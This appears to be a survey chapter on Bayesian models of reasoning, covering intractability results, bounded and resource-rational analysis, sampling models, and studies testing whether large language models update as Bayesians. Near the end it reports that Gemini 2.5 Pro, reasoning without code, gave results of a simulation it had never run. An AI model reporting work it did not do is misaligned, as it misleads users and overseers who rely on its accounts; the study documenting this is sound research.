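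Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that this doesn't help in general. In Liu's model, the possible states, the actions and their values are few and fixed. The decision maker knows exactly how the world produces the signal she observes, but she has no table of likelihoods. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm keeps its accounts and how auditors check them without knowing how probable a particular report would be if the firm were in trouble. Liu calls a method tractable if it takes polynomial time for every signal-producing process.

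Liu shows that no tractable method can always choose the best action unless one action is best in every state, in which case the signal doesn't matter. The proof assumes that the complexity classes P and PP differ. This is true if P and NP differ.

The difficulty arises because a small change in John's probability of being ill can change what he should do. After a positive test, that probability is 0.328, so he should wait. If the disease affected 2.6% of people instead of 2.5%, it would be 0.337, and he should have the treatment. Liu's proof uses this sensitivity. In the party example, a laboratory procedure would draw a guest list at random and be slightly more likely to flag ill people if the list is acceptable. One can set the numbers so that, after a flag, John's probability of being ill is just above one third if more than half of all lists are acceptable, and just below it otherwise.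 Choosing the right action then requires finding out whether more than half the lists are acceptable, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any are.

Accepting a slightly worse choice doesn't help either. If John always has the treatment, he gets at least half of the best expected value whatever the test result, because the treatment gives him all of the best value if he is ill and 4/8 of it if he is healthy. Liu proves that no tractable method without randomness can guarantee more than half after every possible signal, unless P = NP. So, as with Dagum and Luby's result, no such method can offer a better guarantee than ignoring the evidence does. This holds even when the only possible signals are "positive" and "negative".

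The problem gets easier if John's choices only have to be good *on average* across the signals and his method may fail with some small probability. He can then simulate the laboratory procedure many times for ill people and many times for healthy ones, count how often each signal appears, and choose the action that is best according to these counts. The number of simulations he needs grows in proportion to the number of possible signals. This is manageable for a test with two results. But if the signal is a scan of 10 by 10 black or white dots, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible scans, and he will probably never simulate the one in front of him. Liu proves, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that even with these relaxed requirements it is intractable in general to do better than a policy that ignores the signal.

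### Do hard cases matter in practice?

All these theorems concern the worst case. Liu says they don't imply that every signal is difficult to interpret, and suggests studying how often the hard cases arise. Cases like a party with 300 guests and hundreds of conditions may never come up in ordinary life.

There is good evidence that hard problems are often manageable. Neyman notes that scientists use approximate Bayesian methods extensively in physics, biology, machine learning and public health. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow goes further, saying that we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP. In mathematics, for example, P = NP would let a computer efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. AI models now find proofs of important theorems even though nobody has shown that P = NP.

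This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks NP-hardness makes a task hopeless, but it helps the Bayesian less than the mathematician. A proof is easy to check, so an AI system can try thousands of unreliable ideas and keep the one that passes. Nobody knows a comparable way to check a posterior. If two approximate methods give Rosa 0.6 and 0.9 for the same proposition in a large network, finding out which is closer to the correct value can be as hard as the original problem.

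The reply also changes the theory, because if minds do well by mostly meeting easy cases, an explanation of their success has to include what makes those cases easy. Kwisthout and colleagues ask for this explanation and think Bayesian models have great potential if their designers provide it.

Another reply is that rival theories face the same problem. The satisfiability problem involves only logic, so a reasoner who believes things outright and wants to be consistent has to solve it too. Economic theories of rational agents have similar difficulties. Finding an equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, is also believed to be intractable, and Neyman cites a proof that supports this. Intractability is therefore a reason to doubt any theory that requires perfect consistency or the best possible answer on every subject, rather than a reason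 to prefer logic or game theory to Bayesian updating. Wang's NARS avoids the problem because it doesn't require coherence across all its beliefs, but as a result it makes mistakes on problems like John's.

Bayesian updating can still be the ideal for reasoning even if no reasoner can reach it. On this view, reasoning is good to the extent that it *approximates* Bayesian updating. But unless P = NP, no fast method comes close to the Bayesian answer on every problem. One fast reasoner may do well on medical problems and badly on legal ones, while another does the opposite. The ideal doesn't determine which of them reasons better without a further judgement about which problems matter.

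For a single task, an experimenter can choose a restriction that makes inference easy. Judging the ridge is a trivial calculation because there is one height to estimate and two sources of information. A general intelligence can't rely on such restrictions, because almost anything may be relevant to anything else. A volcanic eruption in Iceland can be evidence that a meeting in Madrid will start late, if one of the speakers has to fly. A network that includes all such connections will probably have a large tree-width, but leaving them out will sometimes exclude the fact that matters. Building a new small world for each question, as the tug-of-war system does, keeps every calculation small, but then requires some other process to select what to include.

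### One web or many fragments?

A mind that builds small worlds must also make them consistent with each other or tolerate the contradictions. Even checking a large set of beliefs for contradictions is hard. Someone who is certain of each of the host's conditions has coherent beliefs only if an acceptable guest list exists, so checking coherence is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that could check one combination of truth values in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even that computer couldn't check every combination for 138 independent beliefs in 20 billion years. Real programs use much better methods and often succeed with far larger sets, but success isn't guaranteed.

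Dividing beliefs into separate groups makes the computation much easier. A full table for 300 propositions needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, while 30 tables of ten propositions, with 1,023 numbers in each, need 30,690 in total. But no table shows how a proposition in one group bears on a proposition in another, so beliefs in different groups can conflict without the person noticing.

David Lewis, who devised the betting argument for conditionalization, described his own inconsistent beliefs in a 1982 paper. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, so comparing them in pairs would not have revealed the problem. Lewis thought that his beliefs had been split into fragments that guided him on different occasions, and that he had never used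 all three at once. Someone with 300 beliefs would have to check 4,455,100 sets of three to find every conflict of this kind, and some conflicts involve more than three beliefs.

Experiments suggest that such fragments are common. In a 2012 study, the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked adults with years of science education to judge statements as quickly as possible. Intuition and science agree that the moon goes round the Earth, but they conflict about the sun, which appears to go round the Earth too. In all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics, people were slower and less accurate on statements where intuition and science conflict. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that the naive theory survives alongside the scientific one. Slower answers don't prove that anyone believes both theories at once, but they are hard to explain if learning the science replaced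 the old belief.

People judge block towers well and balance beams poorly, even though the same physics applies to both, which suggests that their knowledge is split into fragments. But the experiment with faces by Houlsby and colleagues suggests that different tasks can share some knowledge, so the fragments may be large and may overlap.

A Bayesian can suppose that each fragment updates correctly by itself, and that dividing beliefs this way makes good use of limited computation. This would fit much of the evidence, but the mechanism claim describes a single system. Something would also have to choose which fragment to use for each question and repair the fragments when they conflict. When Lewis noticed that his three beliefs about Princeton couldn't all be true, he had to decide which one to give up. He couldn't have used conditionalization to decide, because it needs a coherent set of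 probabilities to start from.

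## Limited reasoners and approximate updating

People who can't work out everything their beliefs imply still have to make decisions. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that a theory of rationality should start from this fact. His idea of *bounded rationality* is that a good way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. One example is *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes someone who can choose among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the last five.

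### When ignoring information helps

A satisficer accepts a slightly worse result to save effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that a simple rule can predict better than a method that uses all the evidence, even when there is no need to save effort. His best-known example is *take-the-best*, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. Someone who uses it checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable. If only one of the cities has a team in the top football league, for example, she picks that city and ignores the remaining clues.

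In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects from house prices to school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half the cases in a set and then predicted the other half. On the cases used for learning, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

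Regression lost its lead because it had also learned accidental features of the first half. A café owner has the same problem when she predicts how many customers will come on a Tuesday. Suppose the true averages for the seven days typically differ from the overall average by 2 customers, and the number on any given day varies around that day's average with a standard deviation of 6. After three weeks, she has records of three Tuesdays and 21 days in all. If she uses the average of the three Tuesdays, her expected squared error is 6²/3, or 12. If she ignores the day of the week and uses the average of all 21 days, it is

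2² + 6²/21 = 5.7

She does better by ignoring the day of the week, even though it matters, because three Tuesdays are too few to measure its effect. After thirty weeks, her error is 1.2 if she takes account of the day and 4.2 if she ignores it, so by then she should use it. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, tested simple rules on 63 data sets and found that the rules made substantial progress after only a few examples.

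If the café owner expects the days to be fairly similar, a Bayesian estimate would still use all the evidence and lie between the two averages. Giving the Tuesday average a weight of 0.28 and the overall average 0.72 reduces her expected squared error to 4.6. Jones and Love, who had criticized "Bayesian Fundamentalism", reached a similar conclusion about take-the-best in a 2018 paper with Paula Parpart. They proved that take-the-best is equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, and that ordinary regression lies at the opposite extreme. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did best. But the café owner can choose 0.28 only if she already has a good idea of how much the days differ. Without that knowledge, or the time to acquire it, ignoring the day may be the best she can do.

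### Utility minus the cost of thinking

A good prior still leaves the problem of computation. The main Bayesian response is *resource-rational analysis*, in which researchers look for the best *procedure* for a mind with limited time and memory, and not simply for the best answer. In simplified form, the best procedure is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

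This approach considers only procedures that the brain can carry out. For instance, a brain might be able to count and recall examples but not apply Bayes' theorem. The main drawback of spending time and attention on one decision is that they aren't available for the next. The idea comes from AI, where a program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program would do better on the same machine. Some program always meets this standard, unlike the one set by Solomonoff induction, which no machine can meet.

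Satisficing can be the best procedure in this sense. Suppose a man is selling a bicycle. Offers are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and waiting for each new offer costs him $2 worth of time. If his best offer so far is r, the next one will improve on it by an average of

(100 − r)² / 200

This is more than $2 only when r is below 80, so he should take the first offer of at least $80. Waiting longer would probably bring a higher price, but the increase wouldn't cover the cost of waiting.

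Resource-rational analysis extends the rational analysis behind models such as Oaksford and Chater's. The researcher also makes assumptions about the mind's basic operations and the resources they require, and uses these assumptions to derive the best procedure as well as the best behaviour.

### Deciding from a few samples

The best-known application concerns decisions based on *samples*. A sample is a single possibility that comes to mind, with a chance equal to its posterior probability. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel, and everything she knows gives a probability of 0.7 that the bridge is faster. If she worked this out, she would take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. If she instead imagines one possible state of the traffic and acts on it, she will choose the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3. Her chance of being right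 is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If she takes three samples and follows the majority, she will choose the bridge with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. Her chance of being right is then

0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, argue that one sample may nevertheless be the best policy, because samples take time. They guess that in a typical experiment, acting on a decision takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample. Suppose someone spends an hour on decisions like the driver's, and that each takes 3 seconds to act on and 0.3 seconds per sample:

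| Samples per decision | Decisions in an hour | Accuracy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 50% | 600 |
| 1 | 1,091 | 58% | 633 |
| 3 | 923 | 61% | 566 |
| 101 | 108 | 70% | 76 |

More thought is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. If a wrong decision loses as much as a right one gains, the best number of samples in this example is five. Extra samples help most when the probability is around 0.7, and less when the two answers are almost equally likely or one is almost certain. If all probabilities are equally common and each decision gains or loses one point, decisions gain an average of 1/3 of a point with one sample, 0.4 with three and 0.5 with the full posterior. Deciding from one sample then gains more per hour than deciding from three if acting takes less than nine times as long as drawing a sample. Vul and colleagues similarly find that one sample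 is best when this ratio is below about ten.

People often behave as if they take very few samples. In one experiment, participants learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted seven test objects. The proportion of people who put an object in a given category almost perfectly matched a Bayesian average over all possible sorting rules. But the answers of more than 100 individuals fitted much better with a model in which each person adopted one or a few rules and applied them to all seven objects. People also tend to choose a lever that pays out 70% of the time about 70% of the time, when they would earn more by always choosing it. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 studies of this habit and found that people came closer to always choosing the better option when more money was at stake. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61 (both on logarithmic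 scales), though the studies also differed in other ways.

Mozer and colleagues, who proposed the two-memory account of the film predictions, wrote that they would have accepted a theory with 20 samples per person as essentially Bayesian, but not one with two. Vul and colleagues' calculation shows why two samples might be enough for a sensible person, but it doesn't settle whether such a person counts as Bayesian.

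A few samples can also miss a rare disaster. In Russian roulette, the bullet is in one of six chambers, and someone who imagines three outcomes has a 58% chance, or (5/6)³, of never imagining the fatal one. Vul and colleagues suggest that a mind could protect itself by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* uses a similar idea to argue that people might be using limited time rationally when they readily recall dramatic events.

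The theory also assumes that every sample comes from the correct posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one such sample may require complicated calculations and much time. In hard cases, such as a party with hundreds of guests and conditions, no known method can always produce even one in a reasonable time. The theory can therefore explain why a mind stops after one sample, but it doesn't explain how the mind gets that sample.

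### The Bayesian sampler

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020) used sampling to explain why people's probability judgements are incoherent. The simplest way to turn samples into a probability is to count them. Someone who imagines tomorrow twice and sees rain both times would then be certain of rain, which is rash. In their model, the *Bayesian sampler*, people temper the count with a general-purpose prior:

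estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

Here N is the number of samples, S is the number in which the event happens, and β is the strength of the prior. When β is 1, this is the formula used for the ferry's chance of arriving on time, and two rainy samples out of two give an estimate of 0.75. The correction makes the estimates more accurate. If all probabilities are equally common, estimates from the raw counts of two samples have an average squared error of 1/12, the same as always answering 0.5, while the corrected estimates have an average of 1/24.

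The correction also pulls every estimate towards 0.5. If the underlying probability is P, the average estimate is

(N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose three candidates are equally likely to win an election. With four samples and β = 1, the average estimate for each candidate is 0.39. The three estimates add up to 1.17, so a bookmaker could profit from someone who bet according to them. With two candidates, the estimates still add up to 1 on average, because the pull toward 0.5 raises one as much as it lowers the other.

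To explain the conjunction fallacy, Zhu and colleagues assume that people take fewer samples for "A and B" than for A alone, so the prior has more influence on the estimate for "A and B". Suppose the underlying probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.04. Ten samples give "bank teller" an average estimate of (0.5 + 1)/12, which is 0.125. Four samples give "feminist bank teller" an average estimate of (0.16 + 1)/6, which is about 0.19.

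The model makes exact predictions about which laws of probability people will seem to break. Two of those laws are

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) = 0

The pull towards 0.5 adds β/(N + 2β) to every estimate and scales down the rest. If people take equally many samples for each judgement, the added amounts cancel in the first law, so people should obey it on average. In the second law, the amount is added twice and subtracted once, which leaves β/(N + 2β), so the total should be above zero on average. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already found this pattern in people's judgements. They explained it with a model in which people miscount some of their samples. That model makes the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler for single events, "and" and "or".

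The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the probability of rain given that it is cold. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments that included such judgements, and the Bayesian sampler predicted the average answers better. Either model could better fit the spread of each person's answers, depending on how many samples the researchers assumed.

The frequencies in any one set of samples obey the axioms of probability, so people who reported these frequencies from a single set would be coherent. Correcting each count separately makes their judgments more accurate but incoherent. Someone judging three candidates could be both coherent and more accurate by adding 1 to each count and dividing by N + 3, where N is the number of samples. But she would need to know that there were exactly three possibilities, and for most questions people don't have a complete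 list of the possibilities.

### Does approximating Bayes make a mind rational?

Bayesian philosophers require beliefs to follow Bayesian rules exactly. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that a process that only approximates these rules can't meet this standard, however well it fits human behaviour. For example, people who look at block towers sometimes judge "the tower will fall and the red blocks will land in front of the blue ones" to be more probable than "the tower will fall". A model in which people simulate only some of the blocks can explain this fallacy without showing that it is rational.

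Levy also questions whether minds approximate Bayesian inference at all. A physicist approximates an orbit if she deliberately chooses a method that takes less work, or if her method can come as close to the exact answer as she likes. The people these models describe usually meet neither condition. They aren't trying to save effort on a Bayesian calculation, and they seem to run about three to seven simulations of a tower, far fewer than a physicist would accept.

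A defender of the ideal claim can answer that rationality comes in degrees, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only perfect coherence has value. When Ana's prices for two election tickets added up to $1.10, the bookmaker made 10 cents. If they had added up to $1.02, he would have made only 2 cents. The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued more generally that people benefit from becoming less incoherent, as long as they do it in the right way. The Bayesian sampler shows why that condition matters, since someone who went back to raw counts would become more coherent but less accurate.

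Levy's other argument is that resource-rational analysis changes the subject from *epistemic* rationality, which concerns what to believe given the evidence, to *instrumental* rationality, which concerns how to reach one's goals. The driver may be using her time well when she stops after one sample, but that doesn't make "the tunnel is faster" a well-supported belief. Lieder and Griffiths base their standard on expected utility. They say that thousands of hours of astrophysics can be resource-rational for someone who values knowledge above everything, but that resource-rational thinking might leave someone who doesn't care about such knowledge with serious misconceptions about the universe. This example supports Levy, because a misconception is a poor belief even when correcting it isn't worth the effort. Levy would keep the unlimited Bayesian standard, at least for judging scientific reasoning.

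### Costs that can fit any behaviour

A researcher who can freely choose the penalty for using mental resources can make almost any amount of thinking look optimal. In the calculation that averaged over all probabilities, one sample was best if acting took less than 9 times as long as sampling, and three were best if it took between 9 and 25 times as long. Nobody can time a sample directly, so if a participant seems to take three samples, a researcher can assume that acting takes 20 times as long as sampling and call the participant optimal. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that choosing resources and the penalties for using them gives researchers more freedom, on top of their existing freedom to choose priors and utilities. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that there was no principled way to choose resource limits and that published models made very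 different assumptions about them.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should base their assumptions on independent evidence or test them. Such tests can contradict the theory. In one standard task, people watch moving dots and decide whether more are going left or right. Researchers can calculate how long people should watch to earn the most points per second, but people watch longer than that. This result is informative partly because many psychologists had concluded that people decide too quickly.

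Rahnev, whose experiments with Yeon found that people lose information when they have more than two options, argued in another commentary that no number of successful models could prove people are resource-rational, even if they were. Lieder and Griffiths agree, and say they assume good use of resources only to narrow the search for mental mechanisms. This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it means the method's successes are not evidence that people reason well.

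### Deciding how much to think

To know that one sample is enough, the driver would seemingly have to weigh the benefits of thinking more against the time and effort it would take. That comparison takes thought too, so she would first have to decide whether to make it, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths accept that choosing perfectly how much to think is even harder than making a perfect decision.

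They answer that the driver doesn't have to make this calculation. Evolution, past experience or other people have usually given her a simple rule to follow. When she has to choose between rules, she uses another simple rule. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that people often think too much or too little. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a good rule only has to work well on average across the situations a person is adapted to, so it will sometimes fail.

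Relying on habits stops the regress, but it makes the driver's success depend on how closely new situations resemble old ones. General intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, includes coping with conditions that nobody prepared for. Lieder and Griffiths allow for unfamiliar conditions with a second formula, which averages utility minus cost over all the environments a person might be in, given the information available so far. Calculating that average requires a list of possible environments and a probability for each. The problems of the hypothesis space and the prior therefore return, although the researcher who judges the procedure now faces them instead of the person who uses it.

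### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Resource-rational analysis gives people a reason to take short cuts only when thinking takes time or effort. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tries to state when a reasoner should stop early even if thinking takes neither. In Bogdan's model, a reasoner is unsure how reliable her evidence is. Each new clue tells her something about the question, but usually less than the clue before. It also commits her more firmly to a view about how reliable her evidence is, and Bogdan counts this commitment as a penalty in free energy. She should stop when the next clue would add more commitment than information.

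Bogdan proves that a reasoner who is fairly sure of her reliability should use every clue, while one whose uncertainty exceeds a certain threshold should stop early. In a simulation with 30 clues, the best number to use fell from 30 to 5 as the variance representing this uncertainty rose from 0.05 to 2.

Bogdan also proves that the model makes the same choices as take-the-best if each clue outweighs all the weaker ones together. The weight of a clue is the logarithm of its odds of being right. Clues that are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time have weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the second and third together can't outweigh the first. A Bayesian who used all three clues would therefore also give the answer that the first one favours, so stopping early doesn't change the accuracy of the predictions in this case.

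The argument that stopping early is better depends on counting commitment as a disadvantage. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would not hold if the reasoner maximized expected utility instead. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Bogdan's theorem therefore gives someone who cares only about the outcome of her decision no reason to think less.

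Bogdan tested the theory on seven language models by randomly varying how long they reasoned, and collected 7,875 responses. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5) on questions involving deep uncertainty, such as how to choose between two patients who need the same ventilator. It caused no such drop on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable medium-sized and large models, weaker in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

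The prediction that extra reasoning can hurt gets more support from these results than Bogdan's explanation of it does. Longer answers can also hedge more or drift off the point, and the score for a dilemma about a ventilator depends on what the scorer counts as a good answer. Bogdan suggests a more direct comparison with resource-rational analysis. If short cuts exist to save effort, reasoners should abandon them when thinking takes little effort, but if Bogdan is right, very uncertain reasoners should keep using them even then.

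### What is left of the ideal claim

According to the ideal claim, reasoning is better the closer it comes to Bayesian updating. In resource-rational analysis, its quality depends on its results and on the time and computation it takes. In the hour of quick decisions, taking three samples came closer to the Bayesian answer than taking one, but taking one was the better policy because it produced more correct decisions. Someone who holds the ideal claim has to say that taking three samples is better reasoning but a worse use of time. This position is consistent and close to Levy's, but it implies that better reasoning can lead to less success, when the ideal was supposed to explain success.

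Proponents have described resource rationality in two ways. Lieder (2020), summarizing a doctoral thesis, redefines human rationality as making the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, which would replace the ideal claim. In their joint article, Lieder and Griffiths instead present resource rationality as a tool for building models and say they did not design it as a new norm for judging people. Used only as a modeling tool, it does not change the ideal claim or answer the objections to it.

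In resource-rational analysis, Bayesian updating still often defines the answer that a procedure should approximate, and researchers use probabilities to calculate which procedure does best on average. But the person who follows the procedure need not have coherent beliefs or update by conditionalization. If take-the-best or Wang's NARS gave better results than sampling from a posterior for the same effort, it would be the better choice under resource-rational analysis, so the theory gives no particular support to the mechanism claim.

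## Whether large language models update as Bayesians

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Its developers don't give it a list of hypotheses or build in Bayes' theorem. Yet such models write programs, translate, answer medical questions and prove theorems. If broad ability requires coherent updating, they must have learned it during training.

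Large language models may have learned to update as Bayesians, because training a network to predict well pushes it toward Bayesian prediction. Suppose a network is trained on millions of short records of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with the coins' biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. After s heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (s + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula as for the ferry. A network that predicts well must come close to this rule, even though its designers never mentioned a prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* makes the general point that a Bayesian predictor is, by definition, the one that adapts fastest on average to the tasks in its training mixture.

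### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model that receives "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" will probably continue with "Polish". It has learned the task from two examples, without any change to the numbers stored in the network. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret it as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

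In their account, each training document has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The examples in a prompt are evidence about which concept applies, and the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

P(next word | prompt) = the sum of P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt) over every concept

Suppose one in ten relevant documents gives people's nationalities and the rest give their occupations, and that each example in the prompt is eight times as probable in a nationality document as in an occupation document. The odds on nationalities start at 1 to 9, rise to 8 to 9 after one example, and reach 64 to 9, a probability of about 0.88, after two.

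Prompts made of separate examples differ from ordinary text, because a real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become as good as possible with enough examples, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. They also had to assume that the training text included the right concept.

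They tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from one concept, which left the network nothing to infer. It also failed when the prompts used concepts absent from the training text, another case of misspecification. It is hard to check whether a commercial model's training text contained the concept that a prompt requires.

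### When the order of the examples matters

In the same simulations, reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A Bayesian who treats the examples as *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, would make the same prediction for every order.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*. Suppose three of the first four patients in a drug trial recover. Starting from an even prior, a Bayesian gives the next patient a 4/6, or 2/3, chance of recovery. Now she imagines that patient's result before predicting the one after. An imagined recovery raises her prediction to 5/7, and an imagined failure lowers it to 4/7. The average is

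2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

Imagining a result has taught her nothing, so on average it leaves her prediction where it was.

Falck and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral to continue sequences of coin tosses. Bayesian updating requires that a model's predictions not drift on average as it generates more tosses. When the models generated half as many tosses as they had received, they mostly met this requirement, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Their predictions drifted more often when they generated twice as many tosses as they had received. Most models also failed on shorter continuations when the data were numbers from a bell curve or short written patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

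The test results were good evidence against exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. But the order of sentences usually matters in text, so a Bayesian reader who wasn't sure that it was irrelevant could also fail the test. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples depend on one another, so even perfect inference over documents could be sensitive to the order of the examples. A model that fails the test has made a mistake about the drug trial, but its probabilities could still be coherent.

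Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models fail and measure how much accuracy they lose as a result. The loss is in bits: a predictor loses one bit if it gives the actual outcome half the probability that the Bayesian gave it. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 for one ordering of the examples and 0.7 for another. The average of the model's two answers is exactly right, but using just one ordering loses about 0.03 bits per prediction on average.

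After 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction when there were two possible symbols, and 0.039 and 0.022 when there were four. The researchers had mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into each prediction to rule out extreme ones. With 256 examples, though, a predictor that copies the observed frequencies would do about as well. The models differ from such a predictor when there are only four examples and four possible symbols, because copying the frequencies then almost always gives some symbol a probability of zero. The Qwen models gave unseen symbols some probability, and their predictions, averaged over orderings, were much closer to the Bayesian ones than the copied frequencies were.

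The sensitivity to order seems to come from the information about each word's position that designers add because these networks process many words at once. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look alike. When Chlon and colleagues trained small networks without this information, the order of the coin tosses stopped affecting the predictions. Averaging Qwen's predictions over 16 orderings of the examples raised its accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam only from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

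### Bets on future events

These tests used the probabilities that a model assigns to the next word. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) instead asked models to state their beliefs. They first looked for Dutch books in 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets paired an event with its opposite, ten described the same event in two ways, and ten varied a threshold, such as the price below which Nvidia's shares might fall.

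For almost every combination of model and question type, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction when each question went into a separate chat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.35 to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 0.88 to none, which add up to 1.23. When all the questions in a set went into one chat, Gemini's answers contradicted each other in 10% of the sets, and those of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, did so in only one of the 30.

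Both results need some caution. The models' answers were partly random, and any mismatch counted as a failure, even 0.50 for an event and 0.49 for its opposite. Within one chat, however, a model that has already answered 0.35 only has to subtract that from 1 to give a consistent answer for the opposite event.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) also shows how much a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Vitali and Banaji described a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and revealed that one of them had performed surgery. The models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%, which implies that the surgeon is the doctor. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to state that share first, in all 210 sessions it then put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 100%. When it had to give this probability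 first, its median answer was 95%. The order of the questions also affected people's answers, but less.

### Guessing animals and identifying proteins

Filbry and colleagues next tested how models update as evidence accumulates. In Twenty Questions, a model tried to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared its judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers with a posterior calculated from its judgements of the individual answers. Suppose only an otter and a beaver remain after two answers. If the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for an otter, and 0.9 and 0.4 for a beaver, the otter's posterior should be 0.72/(0.72 + 0.36), or two thirds. Rating the two animals as equally good fits would be inconsistent with the model's judgements of the individual answers.

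The other task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's opinions. It uses eight invented proteins and specifies how each one's properties vary. The model received these details, a prior and the results of up to six experiments, and had to calculate the probability of each protein. A separate exact Bayesian agent did both tasks, choosing its own questions or experiments.

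Five models first answered without *reasoning* (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). All five soon departed from the correct posterior. By the end of both games, the models gave the true answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than the exact Bayesian's. In a small example with four proteins, Gemma 4 31B gave the most probable protein a probability of 0.64, when the correct figure was 0.97.

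With reasoning enabled, Gemma scored 0.97. It matched the exact Bayesian throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and its beliefs in Twenty Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The two other models that could reason also improved greatly. Their remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic mistakes, and they often used thousands of words to recheck an answer that was already right.

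In a harder version, a protein's properties affect one another in complicated ways, and the posterior has no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues calculated the reference answer by simulation. The table shows one example with Gemini 2.5 Pro, rounded to whole percentages:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
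| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly identified simulation as the right method, but reported the results of a simulation it had never run. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42%, so no later experiment could have raised their probability above zero. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and every probability was within 1.4 percentage points of the correct value. Over the whole set of games, Gemini with code did as well as the exact Bayesian.

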